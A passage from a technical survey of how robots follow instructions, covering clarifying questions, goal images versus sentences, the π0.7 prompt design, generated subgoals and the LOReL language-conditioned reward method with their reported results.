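A robot can instead detect that an instruction is ambiguous and ask about it. Much of this work follows KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model reads a text description of the scene and proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option y a confidence f(y), and the software keeps the options with

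f(y) ≥ 1 − q

If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling how often a set of guesses misses the right answer. People mark the right option in N example scenarios, and for each scenario the software computes 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. It then sorts these values from smallest to largest and, to allow an error rate of ε, sets q to the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In new scenarios of the same kind, the options it keeps will include the right one with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, although the robot will then ask more often.

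Suppose there are 99 examples and ε is 0.15. Then q is the 85th value, say 0.7, and the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. For "pick up the mug", the model might give the blue mug 0.5 and the white one 0.4. The software keeps both, so the robot asks which one is meant. For "pick up the white mug", the white one might get 0.9 and the blue one 0.05. The software keeps only the white one, so the robot acts.

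Ren and colleagues had a real robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the arm succeeded in 74% of 50 trials when it could ask for help, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it needed help in 92% of the trials. In a second experiment, with a target of 85%, a mobile robot in an office kitchen succeeded 76% of the time with questions and 51% without. The robot chose an acceptable step 87% of the time, but it missed the target because it sometimes failed to carry out the steps. The method's guarantee does not cover those failures, and it assumes that the text description includes the relevant objects and that people answer correctly.

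KnowNo plans in text and leaves the movements to other software. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined dialogue and motor control in one system, *Ask-to-Clarify*. They trained a small vision-language model on 1,150 synthetic conversations about ambiguous scenes, froze it, and then trained a motor network on 410 demonstrations. When the model was not frozen, training it further for motor control erased its ability to ask questions.

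Lin and colleagues tested the system on 11 real tasks with 20 trials each, using requests such as "put the fruit on the plate" when there were several fruits. It succeeded in 82.7% of trials. π0, an earlier VLA from the makers of π0.5, reached 79.1% when given the clear version of each instruction, so having to ask did not put the new system at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues did not report how π0 does when it has to guess. Most of the tasks had three possible readings and the other two had two, so a robot with perfect motor skills that guessed at random would succeed about 36% of the time.

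Other work addresses which questions to ask. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose questions partly by how many candidate objects the answer would rule out and partly by how easily a person can answer, since even a question that would rule out many objects is of little use if the person has to guess. A robot can also answer some questions without a person, as in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), where it can move around and inspect things to work out what an underspecified task requires.

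All of this depends on noticing that an instruction is ambiguous. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless they get specific guidance. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that models not trained for the task, with up to 72 billion parameters, did poorly when given only the ambiguous instruction. When explicitly prompted to look for ambiguity and ask questions, the largest of these matched their own 2-billion-parameter model.

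### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, p′ the probability that it gets it right after asking, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of a question. Asking is worthwhile when

c < (p′ − p) × L

Suppose a question takes 5 seconds of the person's time, putting back the wrong mug takes 60, and an answer always resolves the ambiguity. If the robot is 50% sure, asking saves an expected 30 seconds, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, asking saves an expected 3 seconds, less than the question takes. If the wrong mug is full of coffee and the drawer is full of papers, L, the loss from a wrong action, is much larger, and the robot should ask even at 95%.

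Current models don't seem to judge well when to ask and when to act. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested six models on whether a robot that had run into trouble should ask or act, at several stated costs per question. Asking was worthwhile up to a cost of about 5.3 on the paper's scale, but none of the six models adjusted properly to the cost. Qwen asked in every episode at every cost, while Llama asked in only 19–29% of them, even when the cost was low. Cosmos's rate of asking ranged from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of the prompt. It seems safer to calculate the threshold for asking outside the model than to have the model weigh the costs.

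Asking questions also fills some gaps in an instruction better than others. Lin and colleagues' tasks were all about which object to use or which block goes on top. A robot could ask how hard to grip the mug, but most people couldn't give a useful answer.

### Is language the better format?

Language is usually better for the person giving the instruction. An instruction takes a few seconds to give and can cover a whole class of outcomes, and the person can make corrections along the way. When the robot arm in Lynch and Sermanet's work got stuck, a person could type "move back" and then repeat the original request.

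Language instructions leave out details that a goal image would fix. Those details have to come from the people who collect and label the data, and from the robot's defaults. Lynch and Sermanet told annotators to write "open the drawer" and leave out the steps of reaching, grasping and pulling. This matches how people talk, and it means the recordings alone determine the grip and the path.

Some of the burden still falls on the user, because the wording that works best depends on the training data. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a second model to reword instructions for a VLA as it works. This improved the VLA's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm in familiar settings. In unfamiliar settings, rewording sometimes lowered performance, so they added a check that keeps the original instruction unless it predicts a reliable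 improvement.

The defaults are easiest to see when there is no instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. The arm moved in every episode, and five of the six policies completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The researchers attribute this to imitation data pairing every input with a demonstrated movement, and to some engineers deleting the frames in which the robot stands still. With a goal-image policy, a user can ask for no change by supplying a picture of the current scene. A language policy has to learn what such a request means from examples, and Lynch and Sermanet's annotators did label at least one window "do nothing".

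Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six policies from moving. Jang and colleagues then retrained one of them, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and setting the target for those examples to holding still. The policies from three training runs never completed a task when the input specified none, but only one reliably kept the arm in place. The retrained policies also still started moving when the instruction described something impossible.

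## Prompts that combine language with images and other information

A sentence can state what matters in a task, while an image can supply physical detail that is hard to put into words. "Open the left drawer" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the handle. A picture of the gripper on the handle does, but it also specifies the positions of irrelevant objects in the scene, such as a stapler.

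Adding an image to a language instruction can help, depending on how the policy combines the two. If the policy had to satisfy both literally, only outcomes that fit both the sentence and the image would count, and there are never more of these than outcomes that fit the sentence alone. Adding an image can therefore reduce under-specification, but it can't reduce over-specification and may well increase it. To get the benefit of both, the policy has to ignore the parts of the image that don't matter, and it can only learn which parts those are from data.

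### One policy for either format

Some earlier systems let the user choose a format instead of combining them. Lynch and Sermanet's policy accepted sentences or goal images because it turned both into the same kind of vector. GRIF, the method in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, trains the two kinds of vector to match. One encoder takes the sentence. The other takes a pair of images, showing the scene at the start and at the end. For each sentence, training minimises

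−log [ e^(C⁺/τ) / (e^(C⁺/τ) + Σ e^(C⁻/τ)) ]

where C⁺ is the similarity between the sentence's vector and that of its own image pair, each C⁻ is the similarity to a pair from another recording, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The loss falls as the right pair stands out from the wrong ones. A second term does the same for each image pair against several sentences.

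GRIF trained its encoders on 7,000 recordings with instructions, then trained its policy on those and another 47,000 without instructions. It was tested on 15 unfamiliar instructions, where a policy trained only on the recordings with instructions never succeeded. GRIF clearly beat all four alternatives on eight of these tasks and roughly matched the best of them on the rest.

The method needed the starting image because requests such as "move the pan to the left" describe a change. It failed almost completely when it matched sentences to the final image alone.

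The sentences used for matching rarely mention details such as the stapler's angle, so training does little to make the image encoder keep them. This probably makes goal images less over-specified, but it can also discard the physical detail that makes a picture useful. Like other methods based on goal images, GRIF is poorly suited to requests such as "pour the water slowly".

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method on 800,000 robot episodes. For each training example, the program randomly blanked out either the sentence or the goal image, so that the finished policy could work from either. On tasks with a WidowX, a small robot arm, success was 25% higher with goal images than with sentences. Lynch and Sermanet had found almost no difference between the two, but their test involved little ambiguity.

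### Subgoals drawn by a model

Most people who give a robot an instruction won't also photograph the finished scene. In SuSIE, a system that Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, an image-editing model supplies the picture:

1. The image model takes the current camera view and the instruction, and draws the scene as it should look a short time later.
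2. A policy that never receives the instruction moves the robot towards that picture for a fixed number of steps.
3. The image model draws a new picture from the new camera view, and the cycle repeats.

The image model doesn't have to predict motor commands, so it could learn from about 75,000 clips of people handling objects as well as from robot recordings. The robot recordings came from BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 60,000 episodes with a WidowX arm.

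Black and colleagues compared three policies with nearly identical networks. One received the sentence, one received a real photograph of the finished scene, and one received generated subgoals.

| Scene | Sentence | Photograph of the finished scene | Generated subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting and objects | 63% | 83% | 87% |
| New background, bell pepper to pick up | 20% | 5% | 50% |
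| Unfamiliar table, some unfamiliar objects | 18% | 78% | 88% |

The last row shows the advantage of images for identifying objects, since the policy had no words for some of them but could move towards them when given a picture. The bell pepper is light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper, and a final photograph of it lying in a bowl doesn't show how to grasp it. A subgoal can show the gripper in position around the pepper. Each figure averages only two to four tasks, so the gap between 83% and 87% means little, but the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

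### The parts of π0.7's prompt

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, takes both formats at once, along with several labels. Its predecessors π0 and π0.5 took only a short text. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the parts of the prompt:

| Part | Example | Who or what supplies it at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Peel vegetables" | The user |
| Subtask | "Pick up the peeler" | A second model, or a person coaching the robot |
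| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views of the desired near future | An image model |
| Speed | 8,000 time steps for the episode | A setting for each task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint positions or gripper position | The operator's choice for the task |

The front camera usually shows best where objects should end up, while the wrist cameras show best how the gripper should hold them.

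The speed, quality and mistake labels help keep an imitation policy from copying the mixture of behaviour in its data. If 40 of 100 recordings show the arm missing the drawer handle at first, people can label those 40 as containing a mistake. The policy can then learn both behaviours, and the operator can request the one without the mistake. The labels therefore let the engineers train π0.7 on failed episodes and earlier models' attempts, which they would otherwise have had to filter out.

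People score the quality of each recording and mark the mistakes, while the speed label is simply the episode's length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. At run time, the operators set the speed to the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task, which is shorter than about 85% of the recordings. For dexterous tasks they also amplify the labels' effect. π0.7 produces a movement by refining random noise, and at each refinement the software computes the correction both with the labels (g₁) and without them (g₀). It then applies

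g = g₁ + β(g₁ − g₀)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2, which pushes the movement further in the direction that the labels favour.

### Dropping parts of the prompt during training

During training, the program randomly removes parts of the prompt so that π0.7 can work with whatever subset it gets later. Only 25% of the examples include subgoal images. In 30% of those, or 7.5% of all examples, the program removes the subtask sentence, so the model has to rely on the images instead. It removes all three labels in 15% of examples. In the rest, it removes each label separately 5% of the time, so a given label is present in about 81% of all examples (0.85 × 0.95). It never removes the control mode.

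Subgoal images are rare in training because they make the training problem much easier. With a future frame in the prompt, the model only has to predict the movement that connects two images. If the prompt always included that frame, training would teach the model little about what the sentence means.

The real subgoal frames come from later in the same recording. A quarter show the end of the current subtask, and the rest come from random moments within the next four seconds. The engineers also added many generated images, because π0.7 gets generated images at run time.

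The model that generates the goal images has 14 billion parameters and started as BAGEL, a general model for understanding and generating images. It generates a new set from the current camera views, the subtask and the labels whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. This takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end processors. The robot keeps moving meanwhile, so it can be following an image based on a view more than five seconds old.

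### What the pictures and labels add

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with and without subgoal images on two kinds of instruction. π0.7 and its predecessors all did well on ordinary instructions, such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did better than its predecessors on unusual ones, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and adding the images improved it further. The image model was trained on far more pictures and captions than any robot, so it can infer that the phrase means a spoon and generate an image of the gripper reaching for one, which makes the policy's problem much easier. The images were also decisive on one task that required the opposite of the usual behavior in the training data.

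The images also helped with physical detail. The company had no recordings of its two-armed UR5e, a large industrial robot, folding laundry. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts on it with 80% success and 85.6% average progress through the task. Ten experienced human operators, also folding shirts on that robot for the first time, reached 80.6% success and 90.9% progress. π0.7 did noticeably worse without the images. The images made little difference on short new tasks such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan, where a few words are probably enough.

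Breaking a task into step-by-step instructions can help as much as adding a picture. In Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer only partly succeeded, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The engineers then used such coaching sessions to train the model that writes subtasks, and the robot could do the task without a coach.

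To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained a version without them. It did worse on all the laundry, espresso and box-building tasks, especially in successes per hour. In a second experiment, they trained eight models on laundry data, four with labels and four without, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but without labels the extra data could make the policy worse. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it shows the effect the labels are meant to have, though it covers only one task.

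### Who chooses the details nobody asked for

The user of π0.7 normally writes only the first line of the prompt, and several models and settings fill in the rest.

Suppose someone says "put the mug away" when a blue mug and a white mug are both on the desk. The second model writes "pick up the mug", and the image model draws the gripper around one of them. The policy receives that picture, which doesn't show that the request was ambiguous, so software that decides whether to ask a question has to run before the image model does. Alternatively, the robot could show the picture to the person before it moves.

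The labels also involve choices. "Quality 5" means whatever the annotators scored highly, and the speed setting favours fast movement. Someone who wants the drawer shut slowly and quietly would have to know that the setting exists.

A generated subgoal is still over-specified, but the extra detail does less harm than in an old photograph. The image model starts from the current view, so the stapler normally stays where it is. The subgoal is also only a few seconds away, so little needs to change. Some of the added detail is even useful. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which nobody had asked for but which suited the larger arm. The people who recorded the training data on a smaller robot had often tilted the gripper.

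Refreshing the picture every four seconds limits how long a bad one lasts but creates more chances for one to appear. If 2% of pictures showed the wrong mug, independently of each other, a 60-second task with 15 pictures would include at least one such picture 26% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Many of these errors would pass before the arm reached anything, but some would persist because once the arm is holding the blue mug, the next picture starts from that scene. Errors due to ambiguity are also unlikely to be independent, since an image model that tends to draw blue mugs may draw one every time.

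### When the picture is wrong

Background errors in the generated images seem to matter least. Black and colleagues found SuSIE's policy fairly robust to objects that the image model wrongly added to the background, and infer that the policy attends mainly to the gripper and the target. When they trained the image model without the clips of people, it added more such objects and made more errors in interpreting tasks. Success fell from 50% to 30% in the bell pepper scene, but only from 88% to 80% in the scene with the unfamiliar table. Showing the wrong target is a more serious error, because SuSIE's policy has no language instruction to compare with the image. The image model also has no information about what the policy can do, so it may draw a grasp that the robot can't carry out.

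Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested which errors in goal images matter for success by giving the same two policies pictures from different image models. Success correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9), but not with photorealism.

Their own generator first marks where the object is and where it should end up, then draws the picture. Its training penalises any change outside the marked areas, which builds in the assumption that everything else should stay put. On chains of five simulated tasks, one policy succeeded 30.9% of the time with these pictures and 4.4% with pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a much larger commercial model. Pictures beat text alone at every chain length from one to five. On a second benchmark of four simple tasks, however, Gemini's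 pictures worked best.

π0.7 has two safeguards that SuSIE lacks. Its training pairs flawed generated pictures with correct movements, which should teach it to discount some of the flaws, and its prompt usually includes the sentence as well. It is less clear what the robot does when the two disagree. A real future frame always agrees with what happened next, so most of the training data contains no such conflicts, and the reported tests compare prompts with and without pictures instead of prompts that contradict themselves.

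Another approach makes the picture less literal. *JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,024 pictures of the finished task for each instruction, without giving the image model a view of the actual scene. The pictures differ in table, layout and camera angle, so only the task itself is consistent during training. This variation helps show which positions matter, without anyone having to arrange real objects. Before each picture reaches the policy, it passes through an encoder that preserves its general content more than its exact appearance.

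On 11 real tasks, this raised the success rate from 77.3% with text alone to 87.3%, using the same base model. With distracting objects added, the gain was larger, from 47.3% to 74.5%. Generated pictures also beat an equal number of real frames from demonstrations, by 11 trials out of 80 with distractors but only 4 out of 80 in each of the other two settings. Such approximate pictures can help the robot choose the right object and action, but they can't show it how to grip a particular mug.

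### Pointing and other kinds of command

A user or a model can also supply visual detail without drawing a whole scene. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to follow six types of command:

- whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot")
- subtasks ("reach for the carrot")
- simple motions ("move left")
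- paths for the gripper, as a list of pixel positions
- points ("grasp the object at" a given pixel)
- combinations of these

Pretrained models generated nearly two million such commands for existing recordings, which originally had about 38,000 task labels.

A point gives some of the information in a goal image while over-specifying the task much less. "Pick up the mug at this pixel" identifies the mug without specifying the stapler's position or the arm's final pose. A point also works for an object whose name the policy doesn't know.

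Chen and colleagues tested which types of command work best by having a person steer the robot, with at least two seconds between commands. When the person could use any type, the robot succeeded in nearly every attempt. Points and paths worked best with unfamiliar objects, and simple motions worked best when the task depended on spatial relations. Every type worked better than giving the robot the task sentence once and leaving it alone. Part of that advantage must come from the person watching and correcting the robot, but that can't explain the differences between the types.

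A vision-language model can give the commands instead of a person. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 the camera images and the history of its earlier commands. Gemini did better when it could choose the type of command than when it could only name subtasks. In one trial, the robot kept reaching for a vegetable instead of a hammer. Repeating "reach for the hammer" would probably have produced the same mistake, so the model switched to "move right and up to the hammer handle".

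## Learning a reward from crowd-sourced descriptions: the LOReL method and its results

LOReL (language-conditioned offline reward learning), which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a sentence describing the task to score outcomes, whereas most of the systems covered so far give the sentence to a policy. A network estimates whether the robot has done the task, and a planner searches for actions that would get a high score. "Offline" means that the networks learn only from existing recordings.

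Specifying tasks with sentences instead of goal images requires data that connects words with images, and Nair and colleagues set out to show that this data could be easy to collect. They could record a robot moving more or less aimlessly and have ordinary people describe the recordings afterwards.

### Training the classifier

Suppose a robot arm moves at random above the desk and bumps the left drawer shut. Someone who watches the recording writes "shut the left drawer". The episode is a poor demonstration, since most of the movement had nothing to do with the drawer, but its first and last images are a good example of a desk before and after someone carries out that instruction.

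LOReL trains a classifier R(s₀, s, l) on such examples. The classifier takes the episode's first image s₀, the current image s and the instruction l, and estimates the probability that the change from s₀ to s completes the instruction.

The training program builds four kinds of example:

- **Whole episodes (positive).** The first and last images of an episode, with that episode's own label.
- **Early and late frames (positive).** An image from near the start and one from near the end, with the same label. A setting α controls how near. At α = 0.25, the images come from the first and last quarters, so an episode of 20 images gives 25 positive pairs instead of one.
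- **Mismatched pairs (negative).** The images from one episode with the label from another.
- **Reversed pairs (negative).** The last image in place of the first and the first in place of the last, with the original label. In reverse, shutting a drawer looks like opening it.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −(average of log R_θ(s₀, s, l) over positives) − (average of log(1 − R_θ(s₀, s, l)) over negatives)

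A positive example that the classifier scores at 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. A negative example with the same score has a loss of about 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The trained classifier's score depends on the labels and negative examples used in training, as well as on the instruction's meaning.

Pairing early frames with late ones yields more positive examples, but it assumes that the change happens in the middle of the episode. If the arm shuts the drawer in the first two steps, a pair that starts at the fourth step shows a shut drawer twice, and the program still labels it "shut the left drawer". Nair and colleagues used these extra positives only on the real robot, with α = 0.25, and set α to 0 in simulation.

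Two other choices help the classifier learn from limited data. LOReL randomly alters the images during training, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on incidental details. It also processes the text with a sentence encoder that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of writing, and keeps the encoder's weights fixed. Such an encoder tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so the classifier may handle "push the drawer in" even if its training labels only included "shut the drawer".

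### Planning with predicted images

A classifier can score a scene but can't move an arm. LOReL therefore adds a visual dynamics model, a network that predicts future camera images from the current image and a sequence of actions. Given an instruction, the system works as follows:

1. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences.
2. The dynamics model predicts what the camera would show after each sequence.
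3. The classifier compares each predicted image with the first image of the episode and scores the change against the instruction.
4. The planner keeps the sequences with the highest scores and draws a new batch that resembles them. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several times.
5. The robot carries out the best sequence found.

The refinement in step 4 uses the cross-entropy method, which, despite its name, is a search procedure and involves no training. Suppose the only choice is how far to push towards the drawer. The first batch might have a mean of 0 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the best pushes are all between 6 and 8 cm, the planner centres the next batch on about 7 cm and narrows the spread. The procedure is the same for a real plan, which contains several numbers for every time step.

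Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, used this kind of planner with goal images. They argue that a dynamics model captures the physics of a scene independently of any task, so one model can serve many tasks and learn from recordings that contain no successes. To test whether planning itself was useful, they compared their planner with a version that used the same learned values to choose actions directly, without predicting images. In a simulated task of pushing one object, the planner succeeded in 55.2% of attempts and the other version in 19.2%.

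Predicted images become less reliable the further ahead they reach. *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (2017) points out that the planner then relies increasingly on its scoring function to estimate the distance to the goal reasonably well. LOReL's classifier learns to separate completed changes from other changes, not to estimate this distance, and nothing in the loss makes its score rise steadily as the arm approaches the drawer. If no sequence in the first batch moves the drawer, they may all score close to zero, so the planner runs into the sparse-reward problem again and has no good basis for choosing among them.

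LOReL partly avoids this problem through its choice of tasks. When the recordings show random behaviour, the only tasks that get labels are ones random behaviour has accomplished, so random action sequences have some chance of accomplishing them during planning too. This also limits the method, because a robot that never picks up a mug by accident provides no positive examples of doing so.

### The simulated comparison

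The main experiment used a simulated Sawyer robot arm with a drawer, a tap, a black mug and a white mug. The data consisted of 50,000 episodes of random behaviour, each 20 steps long. A program with access to the simulator, rather than people, wrote the descriptions.

The six test tasks were to open the drawer, close it, turn the tap left, turn it right, move the black mug right and move the white mug down. Nair and colleagues compared LOReL with five alternatives:

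- taking random actions
- planning towards a goal image with pixel distance
- planning towards a goal image with LPIPS, the measure of perceptual similarity
- language-conditioned imitation of the labelled episodes
- language-conditioned Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action leads to

LOReL succeeded in 56% of attempts, more than 25 percentage points ahead of the next best method and about 30 ahead of planning with LPIPS. Pixel distance did about as well as random actions. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) reports a 29.5% success rate for language-conditioned imitation from images on the same six tasks.

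This data puts imitation at a disadvantage. If the arm wanders for 15 steps and then knocks the drawer shut, an imitation policy learns to wander in response to "close the drawer". LOReL's classifier ignores the path the arm took, and its planner can look for a more direct one. The comparison is therefore better evidence about learning from random behaviour than about learning from skilled demonstrations.

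### New wordings

Nair and colleagues also tested whether LOReL could follow instructions it had not seen in training. They changed the nouns and verbs in the original commands and asked volunteers to phrase the tasks in their own words. Success fell from 56% on the original commands to 46% on the volunteers' versions.

Much of this robustness came from the pretrained encoder. Without it, LOReL's success rate was 16 percentage points lower with the original commands, at 40%, and 25 points lower with the volunteers' wording, at 21%. The drop with the original commands is more surprising, because the classifier had seen those commands in training. The encoder may have helped the classifier combine what it learned from differently worded labels for similar changes.

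A drop of 10 points is small compared with the drops some VLAs show when instructions are paraphrased, but the tasks here were much simpler. There were only six, each with a single action on one of four objects, and a few words were enough to tell them apart.

### Crowd-sourced labels on a real robot

The labels in the second experiment did come from people. Nair and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe 3,000 recorded episodes of a Franka Emika Panda arm. This produced 6,000 labels. After filtering, 1,600 episodes remained for training.

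On five tasks, including "open the right drawer" and "move the stapler", the robot succeeded 66% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 56% in simulation because the tasks were different. The criteria for success were also lenient. This matters little when the same criteria apply to every method, but it makes the percentages a weaker measure of how well the arm finished each task.

Removing parts of the method had very different effects in the two experiments:

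| Version of LOReL | Simulation, labels from a program | Robot, labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56% | 66% |
| No mismatched negatives | 27% | – |
| No reversed negatives | 55% | 36% |
| No early and late frames | – | 32% |
| No filtering of episodes | – | 26% |

The drop to 27% without mismatched negatives is expected. Every sentence in the remaining negative examples also fits its episode when played forwards, so the classifier can separate positives from negatives largely by the direction of time and needs the words much less.

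The reversed negatives made almost no difference in simulation but a large one on the robot, likely because the datasets differ in size. The 50,000 random episodes in simulation contain many drawers opening and many closing, so mismatched pairs already include an opening drawer labeled "close the drawer". The robot's 1,600 episodes yield fewer such pairs, and reversing the images supplies them directly.

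The filtering result shows that careless labels can hurt performance. The robot did worst when the classifier learned from all the episodes, even though the classifier then had nearly twice as much data. The order of the three weaker versions may be due to chance, though. If each version had 50 trials, for example, the gap between 66% and 36% would be about three standard errors, while the gap between 36% and 26% would be about one.

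### Did language win, or did the learned score?

Nair and colleagues conclude that their approach outperforms goal images, and it did on their six simulated tasks. But LOReL took a sentence instead of an image, and it also scored outcomes with a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled episodes from the same scene. The goal-image planners used pixel distance or LPIPS, neither of which was trained on that scene. The gap of about 30 points therefore combines the effects of the goal format and the metric.

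The metric can make a large difference on its own. A year earlier, Tian and colleagues, who included two of LOReL's inventors, had replaced pixel distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps between an image and the goal. Their network learned a value Q, which is related to the number of steps d by

Q = γ^d

where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal one step away has a value of 0.9 and a goal ten steps away has a value of about 0.35. The network learned this from unlabelled recordings with substitute goals, as in hindsight experience replay. For goals that the robot had not reached, the program picked images in which the arm was in nearly the same position but the objects probably weren't. That forced the network to pay attention to the objects.

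A planner using this learned distance opened a real drawer in 8 of 10 attempts and closed it in 7 of 10. An earlier planner that used pixel error opened it in 5 and closed it in none. Both planners received goal images, so the goal format can't explain the difference. The two systems may have differed in other ways, but in simulated pushing tasks Tian and colleagues kept the planner and dynamics model fixed and changed only the distance. Their learned distance beat the two learned alternatives they tried on every task.

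LOReL's comparison would have been more informative with a goal-image planner of this kind. That planner might have done much better than the LPIPS planner, which would have reduced or removed the advantage of language.

Labels, however, help the classifier learn which differences between images don't matter. If 500 episodes have the label "close the drawer" and the mugs end up somewhere different in each, the classifier learns to ignore the mugs. A distance learned from unlabelled images lacks this grouping, so it may still count a misplaced mug as part of the remaining distance. Part of the benefit of LOReL's learned metric therefore comes from using language, and no experiment could completely separate the benefit of the metric from the benefit of language.

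### A closer comparison of the two formats

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the goal's format in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026). They built a simulated two-dimensional scene in which a disc pushes small objects into coloured zones. Every test scene had both a picture of the goal and a sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone". They used the same dynamics model and planner for both.

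The latent planner compares its predictions with the latent vector of the goal image. When the goal is given as a sentence, a small extra network produces the goal vector from the sentence and the current view. Another version divided each task into stages. For a push, these were getting behind the object, pushing it halfway and reaching the zone.

| What the planner receives | Move the disc to a zone | Push in a straight line | Push that needs steering |
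|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the final scene | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| One sentence about the final scene | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| Pictures of each stage | 99% | 62% | 55% |
| A sentence for each stage | 82% | 25% | 25% |

With a single goal, the picture beat the sentence in every case, and by a wide margin on pushing. The column for pushes that need steering is the best evidence, because a policy that always moved in one well-chosen direction, whatever the goal, would solve 20% of the straight pushes but none of those that need steering.

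The sentence did guide the planner. When Strohm and colleagues swapped the named zone with a zone of another colour, the disc ended up closer to the named one in all 300 episodes. They also fed goal pictures through a similar extra network and got almost the same results as with the pictures directly, so the network itself wasn't the obstacle. They attribute the problem to converting a sentence, which describes a set of acceptable end states, into a single goal vector.

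LOReL doesn't have to take that step, because its classifier can give a high score to any outcome that fits the sentence. So these results don't show that LOReL would have done worse than a better goal-image planner, but they do show that language has no automatic advantage when both formats use the same planner and learned representation. The goal images in this test also showed the same scene as the current view, so they lacked much of the accidental detail that an old photograph would contain.

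For pushing, dividing the task into stages mattered more than whether the task was specified with sentences or pictures. Sentences for each stage worked about as well as a picture of the final scene, and pictures of each stage worked far better than either. The gain from stage sentences depended on familiar vocabulary. When the sentences used new nouns for the objects and zones, success on the two kinds of push fell to 9% and 6%.

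### The missing test of crowd labels

The comparison with goal images used descriptions written by a program, which are consistent and, apart from errors in the program, true. Only the robot experiment used crowd-sourced descriptions, and the paper and its supplement report no goal-image or imitation baseline for it. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn a usable reward from crowd-sourced descriptions, but not that such a reward works better than a goal image.

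The distinction is easy to miss because the paper's abstract mentions the crowd-sourced labels and the 25-point lead close together. Garg and colleagues reused the simulated data and describe its labels as crowd-sourced, although a program wrote them.

If crowd labels reduce performance, LOReL's lead over goal images would presumably shrink on a real robot. But a goal-image planner would also face new problems there, such as changing light and shadows. Without a test of both on the same robot, it's hard to say which method's performance would drop more.

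### Later imitation methods on the same data

LOReL's lead over imitation has not lasted. Its simulated dataset became a benchmark, and later imitation methods have done much better on it than the 2021 imitation method did.

Garg and colleagues' method, LISA, uses a small dictionary of skills to connect the sentence to the arm's movements. One network reads the sentence and the recent images and picks a skill from the dictionary. A second network then controls the arm for several steps without access to the sentence. They suggest that this helps with random data because separate skills can represent different ways of doing the same task, which a single policy might mix together.

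*Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea further with a method called DASL. Its skill network runs more slowly than the network that moves the arm, and extra training keeps the skill network from using only a few of the available skills. The table shows success from camera images on the original commands and on wording supplied by people.

| Method | Approach | Original commands | People's wording |
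|---|---|---|---|
| LOReL (2021) | Learned reward and planning | 56% | 46% |
| LISA (2022) | Imitation with skills | 40% | 27% |
| DASL (2026) | Imitation with skills | 53% | 49% |

The differences between LOReL and DASL are small enough to be noise, especially since the figures come from separate papers. Random recordings are evidently more suitable for imitation than the early result suggested. A policy also doesn't need to predict and score many possible futures before the robot moves.

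Combined instructions remained difficult for both approaches. Garg and colleagues wrote 15 new commands that mostly joined two tasks, such as "pull the handle and move black mug down", and allowed 40 steps instead of 20. LOReL's planner succeeded 18.2% of the time, LISA 20.9%, and an ordinary imitation policy without skills 13.3%. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that produces both changes by the end, and a random search is much less likely to find one that produces two changes than one that produces a single change. The classifier receives only the first and current images, so it cannot check whether the two steps happened in the order an instruction specifies.

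### What later systems kept and replaced

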